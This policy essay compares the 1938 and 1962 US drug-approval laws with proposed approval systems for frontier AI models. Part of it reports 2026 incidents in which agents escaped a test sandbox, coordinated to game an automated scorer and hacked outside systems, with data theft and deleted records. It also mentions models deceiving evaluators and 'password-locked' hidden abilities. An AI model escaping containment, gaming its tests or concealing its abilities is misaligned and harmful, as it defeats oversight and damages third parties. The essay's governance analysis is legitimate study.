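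2. An explicit yes. Nobody could ship a new drug until the government had approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If they missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

3. Rules for the investigational stage. The government could require a company to submit animal tests and other preliminary results before giving a drug to people. It could also require each participating doctor to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on to other doctors, and it could demand records and reports of the results.

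4. Patient consent. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their agreement. Senator Jacob Javits of New York secured this clause late in the process, after the thalidomide inquiry had found that many patients did not know. It had a large exception, since a doctor could skip consent where it was "not feasible" or, in his professional judgment, against the patient's interests.

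5. Reports after approval. A company had to keep records of clinical experience with its drug and send the government whatever reports it required. The government could withdraw approval if new evidence meant that the drug was no longer shown to be safe, even if nobody had proved it dangerous. The Secretary could suspend approval at once if there was an imminent hazard to public health.

The consent clause was the only new condition on testing that Congress made compulsory. It let the government decide on the others, and the FDA did so in regulations that took effect in 1963. According to Kelsey, who became head of the branch that enforced the regulations, companies had to describe their planned trials before starting, name each new investigator, report at least once a year and tell the FDA immediately about any alarming side effect.

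### Whether the law fitted the disaster

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe and harmed people. Congress already required proof of safety, yet the best-known part of the new law required proof of effectiveness. This was largely because Kefauver had put an effectiveness rule in his bill before he or anyone else in Congress knew about the birth defects. The scandal then won the bill the votes it needed. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that focusing too much on one drug, even thalidomide, can hide the longer institutional history behind a reform.

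Hooper and Henderson think the mismatch discredits the law. They point out that the FDA could have rejected thalidomide under the 1938 rules, and they argue that the 1962 rules would not have caught it. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who say that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent needed to reveal the defect, and that the trials in a typical application might have been too small to show it. On this view, Americans were lucky that Kelsey's requests for data caused a delay, during which the danger became clear from patients in other countries. Hooper and Henderson blame the effectiveness rule for far more deaths than thalidomide caused, because fewer new drugs reached patients after 1962.

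Good evidence supports the claim that ordinary testing would have missed the problem. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, says that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Even Taussig, who was not an opponent of regulation, was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug. Kelsey recalls that by September 1961 there was talk of releasing it with a label saying that its safety in pregnancy was unknown, as the agency had done with other drugs.

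But Kelsey had asked for case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy, a more specific request than ordinary testing. Lenz found the link by asking mothers about the drug by name, so an honest answer to Kelsey might well have revealed it too. The 1938 Act gave her the authority to make this request, which supports Hooper and Henderson's argument about the law but not their claim that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect a danger.

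They also claim that Kelsey disliked taking a stand on any drug, and that she delayed thalidomide because she had lost part of Merrell's file and kept asking for more data to hide the loss. Both claims rely on the recollection of one man, Solomon Steiner, whom they describe as her colleague at Lederle Laboratories, a drug company where she supposedly worked after leaving the FDA. According to other accounts, she worked at the FDA until she was 90. Her known connection with Lederle was a company-funded teaching fellowship at a university in South Dakota from 1954 to 1957, before she joined the FDA.

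The rest of the evidence also counts against Steiner's version. Three reviewers in separate departments found deficiencies, and Warsh (2018), Kelsey's biographer, writes that the team vetted the application meticulously. Merrell complained about Kelsey to her superiors, and if it had already sent the data she wanted, it would have had every reason to tell them. Kelsey also apparently approved the other drug assigned to her at the same time, an enema. She may have mislaid some papers, but that would not explain the gaps her colleagues found.

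The effectiveness rule also had some bearing on thalidomide. Kelsey's first complaint, months before she heard of nerve damage, was that Merrell's studies did not support its claims. According to Tantibanchachai, the company recommended thalidomide for conditions as varied as alcoholism, asthma, tuberculosis and poor schoolwork. Under the 1962 Act, it would have had to support each claim on the label with controlled studies or drop the claim. Those studies might not have included any pregnant women, but they would have taken time, and the delay in approving thalidomide protected Americans.

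The investigational rules are a better answer to the charge that the law missed its target. About ten of the 17 American babies in the FDA's count were harmed by tablets Merrell had handed out before approval, and the effectiveness rule would not have protected them. Hooper and Henderson do not discuss the part of the Act that dealt with such tablets. The investigational rules would have made it much harder for Merrell to supply more than 1,200 doctors while the FDA believed there were about forty. Some women might have declined the pill if their doctors had told them it was experimental. When Murray telephoned on 30 November 1961, the agency would already have had the names of the doctors who held the drug and could have started collecting it that week. The rules would not have guaranteed that anyone discovered the danger sooner, since a company could have submitted clean results from rats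 and gone ahead.

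## Why these disasters changed the law, and whether AI incidents have

The usual explanation of the two drug laws is that a tragedy outraged the public and Congress responded. Akst, for instance, describes the FDA's role in regulating new medicines as "born out of tragedy". *Certified Safe* seems to rely on the same idea when it compares AI today to the calm before the elixir deaths.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) call this the "tragedy narrative" and examine it in the case of the 1938 Act. They quote a version by the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unrestrained market and "the outcry spurs elected officials to promulgate governmental regulation". The main rival explanation is capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the firms it covers. If the tragedy narrative is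 right, a bad enough accident may lead to an FDA for AI without further effort from its supporters.

### The tragedy narrative and the 1938 Act

The order of events in this narrative is partly wrong. The congressional hearings that Carpenter and Sin cite began in December 1933, almost four years before anyone took the elixir. Senators heard more witnesses in early 1934 and in March 1935, and a House subcommittee spent twelve days on the subject that summer. The Senate passed a reform bill, S. 5, in March 1937, about six months before Massengill sent out its first bottles.

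Public anger was real, but it may have been less widespread than the narrative suggests. According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), mothers of young victims in Oklahoma and nearby states wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations supported the strongest possible law. Ballentine reprints one of the letters, from a woman whose daughter Joan had died in great pain after seeing a doctor for the first time. The wider public followed the legislation much less closely. The *New York Times* apparently ran only one front-page story on the bill during the whole campaign, in April 1935, and only three important newspapers supported it consistently. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

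Officials used the deaths to argue for legislation. On 16 November 1937 the Senate directed the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's parent department, to give a full account of the affair. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from a British defence body for doctors and dentists, explains that the official report included the mother's letter and a photograph. The report presented the deaths as avoidable and a new law as the way to prevent more. Congress then used it to redraft the stalled bill.

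This fits the account in Carpenter's later book on the FDA, *Reputation and Power*. A reviewer for Reason, a libertarian publisher, credits Carpenter with documenting how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to widen their influence. The reviewer is critical of the agency, but a sympathetic reader could accept the same facts. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had wanted a stronger law for years and had good reasons to.

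The elixir deaths did not start the reform, and without the earlier work Congress would have had much less to pass.

### What the two cases had in common

The events of 1937–38 and 1961–62 shared five conditions that a disaster by itself does not supply.

1. A stalled bill. By 1937, in Ballentine's account, lawmakers had settled most of their arguments over the food and drug bill, but it was going nowhere. Kefauver's bill was in a similar position in mid-1962, after hearings that dated back to 1959. Its supporters already had a text and needed votes.

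2. One named product and victims whom people could picture. Many of those who died from the elixir were children with sore throats. They fell ill and died within about one to three weeks, soon enough for doctors in Tulsa to connect the deaths with the medicine. Thalidomide had few known American victims, but its effects were visible at birth, and newspapers could also tell the story of Frances Kelsey.

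3. Officials with clauses ready. The FDA had been seeking new powers since Roosevelt's election, including factory inspections, control of advertising and a ban on false claims of cures. In 1962 it supplied Kefauver with clauses on drug testing.

4. A remedy that seemed to fit. A rule that makers must test a drug before selling it was an obvious answer to a company that had not tested one. The effectiveness rule of 1962 was a looser fit, but few people objected at the time.

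5. Somebody who steered the press. The Department of Agriculture did this with its report, and Kefauver's staff did it by leaking the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*.

The dates from 1962 are good evidence for the last of these. Neither Lenz's announcement nor Taussig's testimony to the House was enough to save Kefauver's bill, but Kennedy signed it 87 days after the *Post* ran its story. Most of the relevant facts had been available for months, but few American voters had heard them.

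Two laws are a weak basis for a general rule, however, because some of these shared conditions may have been incidental. Disasters that did not lead to a law can help check which conditions mattered.

### Drug harms that produced no law

In 1937 Campbell argued that the elixir was not a freak event and listed several other harmful drugs, in a passage Ballentine quotes. Dinitrophenol, which people took to lose weight, had killed some users and blinded others, and was still doing so. Cinchophen, which doctors often recommended for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. Thyroid and radium preparations had also poisoned people, sometimes slowly. None of this harm had led Congress to change the law.

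Radium is the easiest case to explain, because Congress had no reform bill ready to pass. The case had a named product, the radium tonic Radithor, and a famous victim, the industrialist Eben Byers, but Byers died in 1932, a year before the first reform bill.

Dinitrophenol is a harder test, because it kept killing and blinding people while Congress was considering reform bills and the FDA was pressing for one. The main difference from the elixir seems to be that dinitrophenol's injuries were scattered over several years, whereas the elixir deaths came within weeks of each other and every bottle came from one company. Campbell admitted that nobody could accurately estimate the damage from untried drugs of this kind. A further complication with cinchophen was that it was an accepted treatment for pain, so doctors and patients had a reason to keep using it.

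Timing is another possible explanation. Lawmakers were still fighting over what the bill should contain in 1934 and 1935 but had mostly stopped by 1937, so a well-publicised poisoning that year might have had the same effect whatever the product. One success and a handful of failures are too few to tell the two explanations apart, and both probably played a part.

The earlier poisonings still helped the reformers somewhat, because Campbell could cite them, like the cases in the "Chamber of Horrors", as evidence of a pattern.

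### The AI security incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how an automatic scorer was marking their test,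 so that they could trick it into passing them.

These figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days on site and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that the text points out every redaction important to the conclusions.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, from January, that it had missed in its first search. In all four, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model took user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published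 harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security firm's database.

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on operational mistakes. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

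### The political response

Congress did not react strongly until September. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the growing alarm to two other events. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. These warnings from insiders seem to have created more of the urgency than the July break-ins did.

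On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition extended well beyond AI specialists and included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further, but they did not ask for premarket approval.

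The Senate was already working on an AI safety bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had nearly lost its chance to act before the November elections. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

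By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. The only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing by then was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) described many competing proposals and a main Senate bill that was still far from agreement.

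Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, but observers disagree about how much AI had to do with it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because a voter can call several issues major and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The poll also combined AI with data centres, on which voters had strong and specific views. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry.

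On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. A lawsuit is the lowest level of control, though it may change how OpenAI tests its models.

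Congress does not appear to have passed any AI safety statute in response to the incidents. On 1 December, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was still arguing, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails.

### Which conditions were present in 2026

The clearest difference is that in October 1937 reformers had a bill, S. 5, that the Senate had already passed. In September 2026 senators were still negotiating what their bill should contain, and members of both houses were promoting alternatives. Several of these could be useful drafts for a later Congress, but none had advanced as far as S. 5 had.

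OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack was well known, but the victims of the AI incidents were much harder to picture. The known damage was to computer systems and data. The September letter was mainly about what more powerful systems might do, and it did not describe anyone hurt by the break-ins. OpenAI also defended itself by saying that all the major labs face the same problem, which spreads the blame across an industry, whereas Massengill was the only maker of its elixir.

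Premarket approval is a less obvious remedy for these incidents than it was for the elixir. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests of the kind it runs before release. A rule that only barred companies from releasing a model without approval would not have applied yet. The closer drug precedent is Merrell's distribution of thalidomide during the investigational stage, which led Congress to add controls on drug testing. A similar AI law would need to cover how companies contain and supervise unreleased models.

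No federal body seems to have done what the FDA and its parent department did in 1937. Most of the public evidence about the AI incidents came from the companies or from METR, which worked at OpenAI with the company's agreement. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but an organisation that relies on companies' goodwill is unlikely to campaign as Campbell did.

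### Two readings of the delay

One reading is that AI legislation is taking no longer than usual. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the 1938 Act, describes a five-year struggle between interest groups, and the 1906 Act followed more than a quarter of a century of failed bills. Even after the elixir deaths, when a bill had already passed the Senate, it took more than eight months for the 1938 Act to be signed. Only four and a half months passed between OpenAI's announcement and early December 2026, and an election took up much of that time.

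One weakness of this comparison is that most of the five years came before the elixir deaths. Congress acted fairly quickly after the deaths, and faster still in 1962 after the *Post* story. The long delay should therefore reassure reformers only if the 2026 break-ins are more like the dinitrophenol cases, which were early warnings that added to the evidence, than like the elixir deaths.

The other reading is that Congress does not respond to harm without visible victims, even when experts find it alarming. Action elsewhere gives this some support. Voters acted against data centres, which they can see and blame for higher bills. Before California sued over the hacking, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot, alleging harm to children and encouragement of suicide. But state lawyers may simply find it easier to bring a case when a consumer has been injured, so these suits do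 not prove that politicians are indifferent to other risks.

Dinitrophenol also counts against a simple version of this second reading. It had killed and blinded people, and Congress already had bills it could pass, but it did not pass a law in response. Visible victims helped in 1937 and 1962, but they were not enough by themselves.

The lack of a bill explains the inaction in autumn 2026 at least as well as the lack of victims does, and Congress can write a bill without a disaster. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation became much more likely after the midterms. If the new Congress passes it without a mass-casualty event, the second reading will look wrong. The legislation would still need the signature of a president who opposed regulation in September, or enough votes to override a veto.

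## How proposed approval systems for AI models would work

If Congress decides to require approval for AI models, it can draw on existing proposals. Lawyers, research institutes, senators and the head of OpenAI have put forward schemes since 2017, and one is detailed enough to name the forms. The proposals differ over what the government would decide: whether a company may operate, whether a particular model is safe, or only whether the company has let officials test it. They also differ over how early in a model's life the government would decide.

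### History: proposals from 2017 to 2024

Several later proposals cite Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, wanted to bar the sale or distribution of certain new algorithms until an agency had approved them. The developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt was concerned with machine-learning systems that drive cars, assist surgeons or run a power grid. When such systems fail, their developers often cannot explain why. For example, when IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess at the reason.

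The approval standard comes from drug law, except for the clause on misuse. Tutt also concluded from the elixir and thalidomide disasters that the agency should be set up before harm occurs. His account of crisis and response leaves out the stalled bills behind both drug laws, but his advice does not depend on that account. He modeled the agency's structure mainly on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates financial products.

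In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A model would have to pass specific capability evaluations before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), his written statement, suggested licensing or registration for developing powerful models as well as releasing them.

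Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, made the comparison with the FDA. He wanted developers to make a "safety case" to outside scientists, explaining why a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and he wanted an agency that could recall models. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for risky uses of AI to rules for the technology itself. Altman had changed his emphasis by May 2025, when he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

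Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law in September 2023. According to *Certified Safe*, a new oversight body would license developers that maintained programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. It could audit applicants and would run a public database of serious incidents. The reporting duty resembles the one the FDA imposes, but on this description the government would license the firm, much as it certifies a mammography clinic, rather than approve each model.

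Two research institutes then looked at the FDA's powers more closely. *Safe before sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, focused on oversight that continues after approval. *Certified Safe* takes several features from it, including the FDA's power to inspect a company's data and systems at will, a central registry of incidents, and a unique identifier for each approved medical device.

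The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), asked which legal powers an AI regulator would need. It attributed much of the FDA's influence to the agency's control over which products enter the market. But it was wary of copying the FDA, because approval could turn into "check-box certification", distract from the enforcement powers governments already have, and give companies a chance to capture their regulator.

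Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 that developers should have to buy oversight from competing private regulators. *Certified Safe* argues that this is unlikely to work for frontier models, because a handful of developers could not support a competitive market and private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned. Developers would also have to hand over extremely valuable models to small firms.

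### *Certified Safe*, step by step

The most detailed design is in *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, which proposes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A project could move from one stage to the next only with this regulator's agreement, whereas under the 1938 drug law the regulator's silence counted as approval.

1. Planning. The developer reports how much computing power, or "compute", it intends to use for training. The remaining steps apply above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which no known model had reached at the time. The regulator could also bring in a slightly smaller model with an unusual design.

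2. Training authorisation. A board of officials and independent experts examines the developer's application. It covers the model's design and data, the training timetable, the planned release, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also forecast how well the model will perform at set checkpoints during training, give a margin of error, and justify the forecast.

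3. Monitored training. The developer tests saved versions of the model at the checkpoints, and inspectors check that the work matches the authorisation. Meanwhile the two sides agree a "certification basis", which is the list of requirements that the finished model must meet, and a plan for testing each one.

4. Tests. The developer runs the tests, which must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones.

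5. Deployment card. If the board is satisfied, it issues a card that sets out where and how the company may offer the model. Any other deployment is illegal.

6. Continuing duties. The company tests the model again from time to time, reports harmful incidents and near misses, and accepts inspections. The regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The safety and security requirements in the certification basis would set the standard of safety, but the proposal does not list them. It specifies only that they should be specific, testable and, taken together, comprehensive. Unlike a drug maker, the developer would not have to prove that its product was effective, and the board would not carry out the formal weighing of benefits against risks that Marcus suggested.

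### An imagined model

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Tern with 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants to offer Tern to the public as a chatbot and also as an agent that can act on the internet. The company forecasts that, halfway through training, Tern will complete 20–30% of a set of hacking tasks. The board accepts the forecast and authorises training. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

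At the halfway point, Tern completes 45% of the tasks. The company has to revise its later forecasts, which now predict a model much better at hacking than the board had authorised. The board pauses training until the company improves its security. It also adds a special condition to the certification basis, that Tern must not break into systems without permission. Aviation regulators also add special conditions for unusual aircraft, and set 32 for the Airbus A380.

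Training resumes, and the company tests the finished model on a sealed network. The chatbot meets every requirement, but the agent breaks into a dummy server in three of 1,000 trials, and the limit is one. The company could retrain Tern, but it would have to repeat many of the tests, so it drops the agent from its application. It receives a card for the chatbot alone.

Six months later, outside programmers publish software that makes chatbots much better at long tasks. The company tests Tern again with this software, and Tern fails several requirements it used to meet. The regulator suspends the certificate, although nobody has yet shown that Tern harmed anyone.

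The company bears the burden of proof throughout, as it does for a new drug. A real board would have more trouble with the limit of one break-in per 1,000 trials, because it would have to choose and defend that number. *Certified Safe* concedes that there is no reliable way to put a probability on most large-scale harms from AI.

### Why the design follows aircraft certification

The proposal takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. Timing is part of the reason. Drug trials run in phases, each designed around earlier results, and together can take a decade. AI training takes several months and produces a model that engineers can test immediately, like a prototype aircraft. The regulator can settle the requirements during training, so certification adds less delay.

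Drug approval relies on large samples and long experience of how drugs cause harm. *Certified Safe* quotes a 2024 paper on AI approval by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who also wrote a history of how the FDA gained its powers. They think AI fits poorly into a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". A list of engineering requirements seems to avoid some of that problem.

One FAA rule requires a twin-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet after take-off. Engineers know why that number matters, and a test flight can check it. AI developers have few requirements of this kind, because they do not understand their models nearly as well as engineers understand aircraft.

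The proposal also cites the FAA's safety record, counting two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which happened abroad. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for that aircraft and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, so even the FAA's much-admired approval process depended on what the manufacturer chose to disclose.

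### The difficulties it admits

*Certified Safe* rates five obstacles to its own scheme as "deep", meaning that approval will not work without much more research. It considers the certification basis perhaps the most threatening. This is usually drawn up by listing every way a product could cause harm and writing a requirement for each. With a technology this new, the list may miss dangers that nobody has thought of, or harms that arise when several small failures combine. The tests behind the requirements also stop being useful, since new models tend to reach top scores on a benchmark within a few years.

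Even with a good list, a developer has to show that its model complies. Tests of AI agents are often unreliable, and in some experiments models have deceived the people evaluating them. A dangerous model could pass a weak test, giving officials false confidence.

Companies might also cheat by getting one model certified and releasing another, or by secretly letting their own engineers use an uncertified model. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked" so that its abilities stay hidden without the password. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee who defied his supervisors eventually told regulators, which is why the proposal would protect and reward whistleblowers.

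The compute threshold becomes less useful over time. Training a model with the capabilities that the threshold implied cost over $150 million in 2024. The proposal cites a projection that this cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and to under $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch dangerous models that need less compute. One possible answer is a series of thresholds, with light duties at the lowest and full certification at the highest.

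The remaining difficulty is that approval would delay releases in an industry where no company's lead lasts more than a year. Reviews may get faster as regulators gain experience. The FDA's median review time for new drugs, for example, fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But even 11 months would be a very long wait for an AI developer.

Cheating, delay and the falling cost of compute are familiar problems for regulators, who could reduce them with inspections, staff and revised rules. Defining what a safe model must do and checking that a model does it are more basic problems, because an approval has little value unless someone can do both.

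### The 2025 bill

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Expert teams would try to get round the model's safeguards, and the department would send the developer a report on the risks. Anyone who refused to take part, or released a covered model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

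Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until it met the required safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria. Developers must take part in testing, but they do not need a good result, and the department has no stated power to refuse a release. A company could apparently receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The department might argue that a developer has not taken part until the tests are finished, which would let it delay a release but not forbid one. The 1938 drug law was stricter because it required officials to refuse a drug that had not been shown to be safe.

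The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a reasonable approach when certification standards have not yet been written, because officials would test many models before deciding what a safe one looks like. In the meantime, the public would depend on companies to act on bad reports.

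The compute threshold would be hard to change, because Congress would have to pass a resolution approving any new definition of covered models that the department proposed. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator change the threshold on its own, which seems wiser if training costs fall as fast as the paper predicts.

The Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026. A much broader bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title on AI with headings that match the Senate bill's, so the idea may have support beyond its two authors.

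### Where the gate stands

Tutt's scheme would apply when a company sells or distributes an algorithm. Under the 2025 bill, a company "deploys" a model when it gives access to someone outside the company. The duty to take part in testing begins before deployment, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. Officials could therefore find out about an unreleased model, but they could not stop the company from training it, testing it or using it internally.

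A model can do harm at each of those stages. The weights may exist as a single file as soon as training ends, and a thief who copies them gets the whole model. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests. *Certified Safe* considers internal use one of the most serious risks because outsiders can see so little of it. Its proposal requires approval before training and again before any deployment, including deployment to a company's own staff. Under that rule, Tern's engineers could not have used the model for their daily work without a card permitting it.

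Congress closed a similar gap in 1962, after Merrell's distribution of thalidomide, by adding rules for the investigational stage. An AI law modeled on those rules could require a developer to show test results from a smaller model, in place of animal results, before giving a larger model dangerous tools. It could also require the developer to name everyone with access, keep logs, and report any escape immediately.

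Some parts of the 1962 law would not transfer well to AI. Drug trials mainly endanger the people who take the drug, so Congress could protect them by requiring doctors to ask for their consent. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have agreed to it, so an AI rule would have to rely on containment. The 1962 rules also did not require a company to get permission before making a new compound in its laboratory, so a licence to train a model would go further than the drug precedent.

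The scheme in *Certified Safe* might have prevented some of the 2026 incidents. It calls for dangerous tests to be run in protected environments and would let officials observe the tests. An inspector could have checked beforehand whether Anthropic's tests were really cut off from the internet, but might have missed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, since OpenAI had missed it too.

There are good arguments against requiring approval before training. A board would have to rely on a forecast because the model does not exist yet, and new abilities sometimes appear without warning. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that developers and the public learn how to make AI safe by using it while it is still fairly weak. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first law might require approval only before release, with approval before training added later.

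Enforcement is easier at the training stage than after a model exists. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and the proposal rates secret training as a "shallow" problem. It rates secret internal use as a deep problem, because a company only has to copy a model it already has. If developers needed permission to train, the regulator would at least know which models existed and where to send inspectors.

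## What governments can do now to hold back an AI model

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced one of the most capable models off the market three days after its release, using powers Congress had granted it to control exports.

Three questions help compare a government's powers to hold back an AI model with drug approval: who must prove what, what happens if the government says nothing, and what it can do to a product it judges unsafe.

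| Power | Who must prove what | If the government says nothing | If it judges the product unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | The maker must show that a drug is safe | The drug can go on sale after 60 days | It can refuse the drug before the deadline, or suspend it later after a hearing |
| 1962 drug law | The maker must show that a drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market | It can refuse or withdraw approval, or suspend it at once if the hazard is imminent |
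| US executive order, June 2026 | Nobody has to prove anything; a developer may offer access | The developer can release the model | It has no power under the order to stop a release |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department makes its own assessment, which the developer must then answer | The model stays available until a letter arrives, and restricted afterwards | It can require a licence before any foreign national uses the model |
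| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies promise independent audits | The developer can release the model | It has no power under the accord to stop a release |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The developer would have to show reasonable precautions on request | The developer could apparently release the model | It could block the release, and the developer could sue |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer could release the model | It could ask a court to block the model |
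| EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks | The developer can release the model | The European Commission can restrict the model and fine the developer |

### The order of 2 June

In early May the administration seemed to be moving towards premarket approval of AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, so that officials could see what the models could do. The next day Kevin Hassett made his remark comparing AI models to FDA drugs.

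The order that followed was much weaker. President Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as not wanting to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, so the last changes were probably small.

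The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports say they end at public release.

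The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

A developer can ignore all this without penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner itself.

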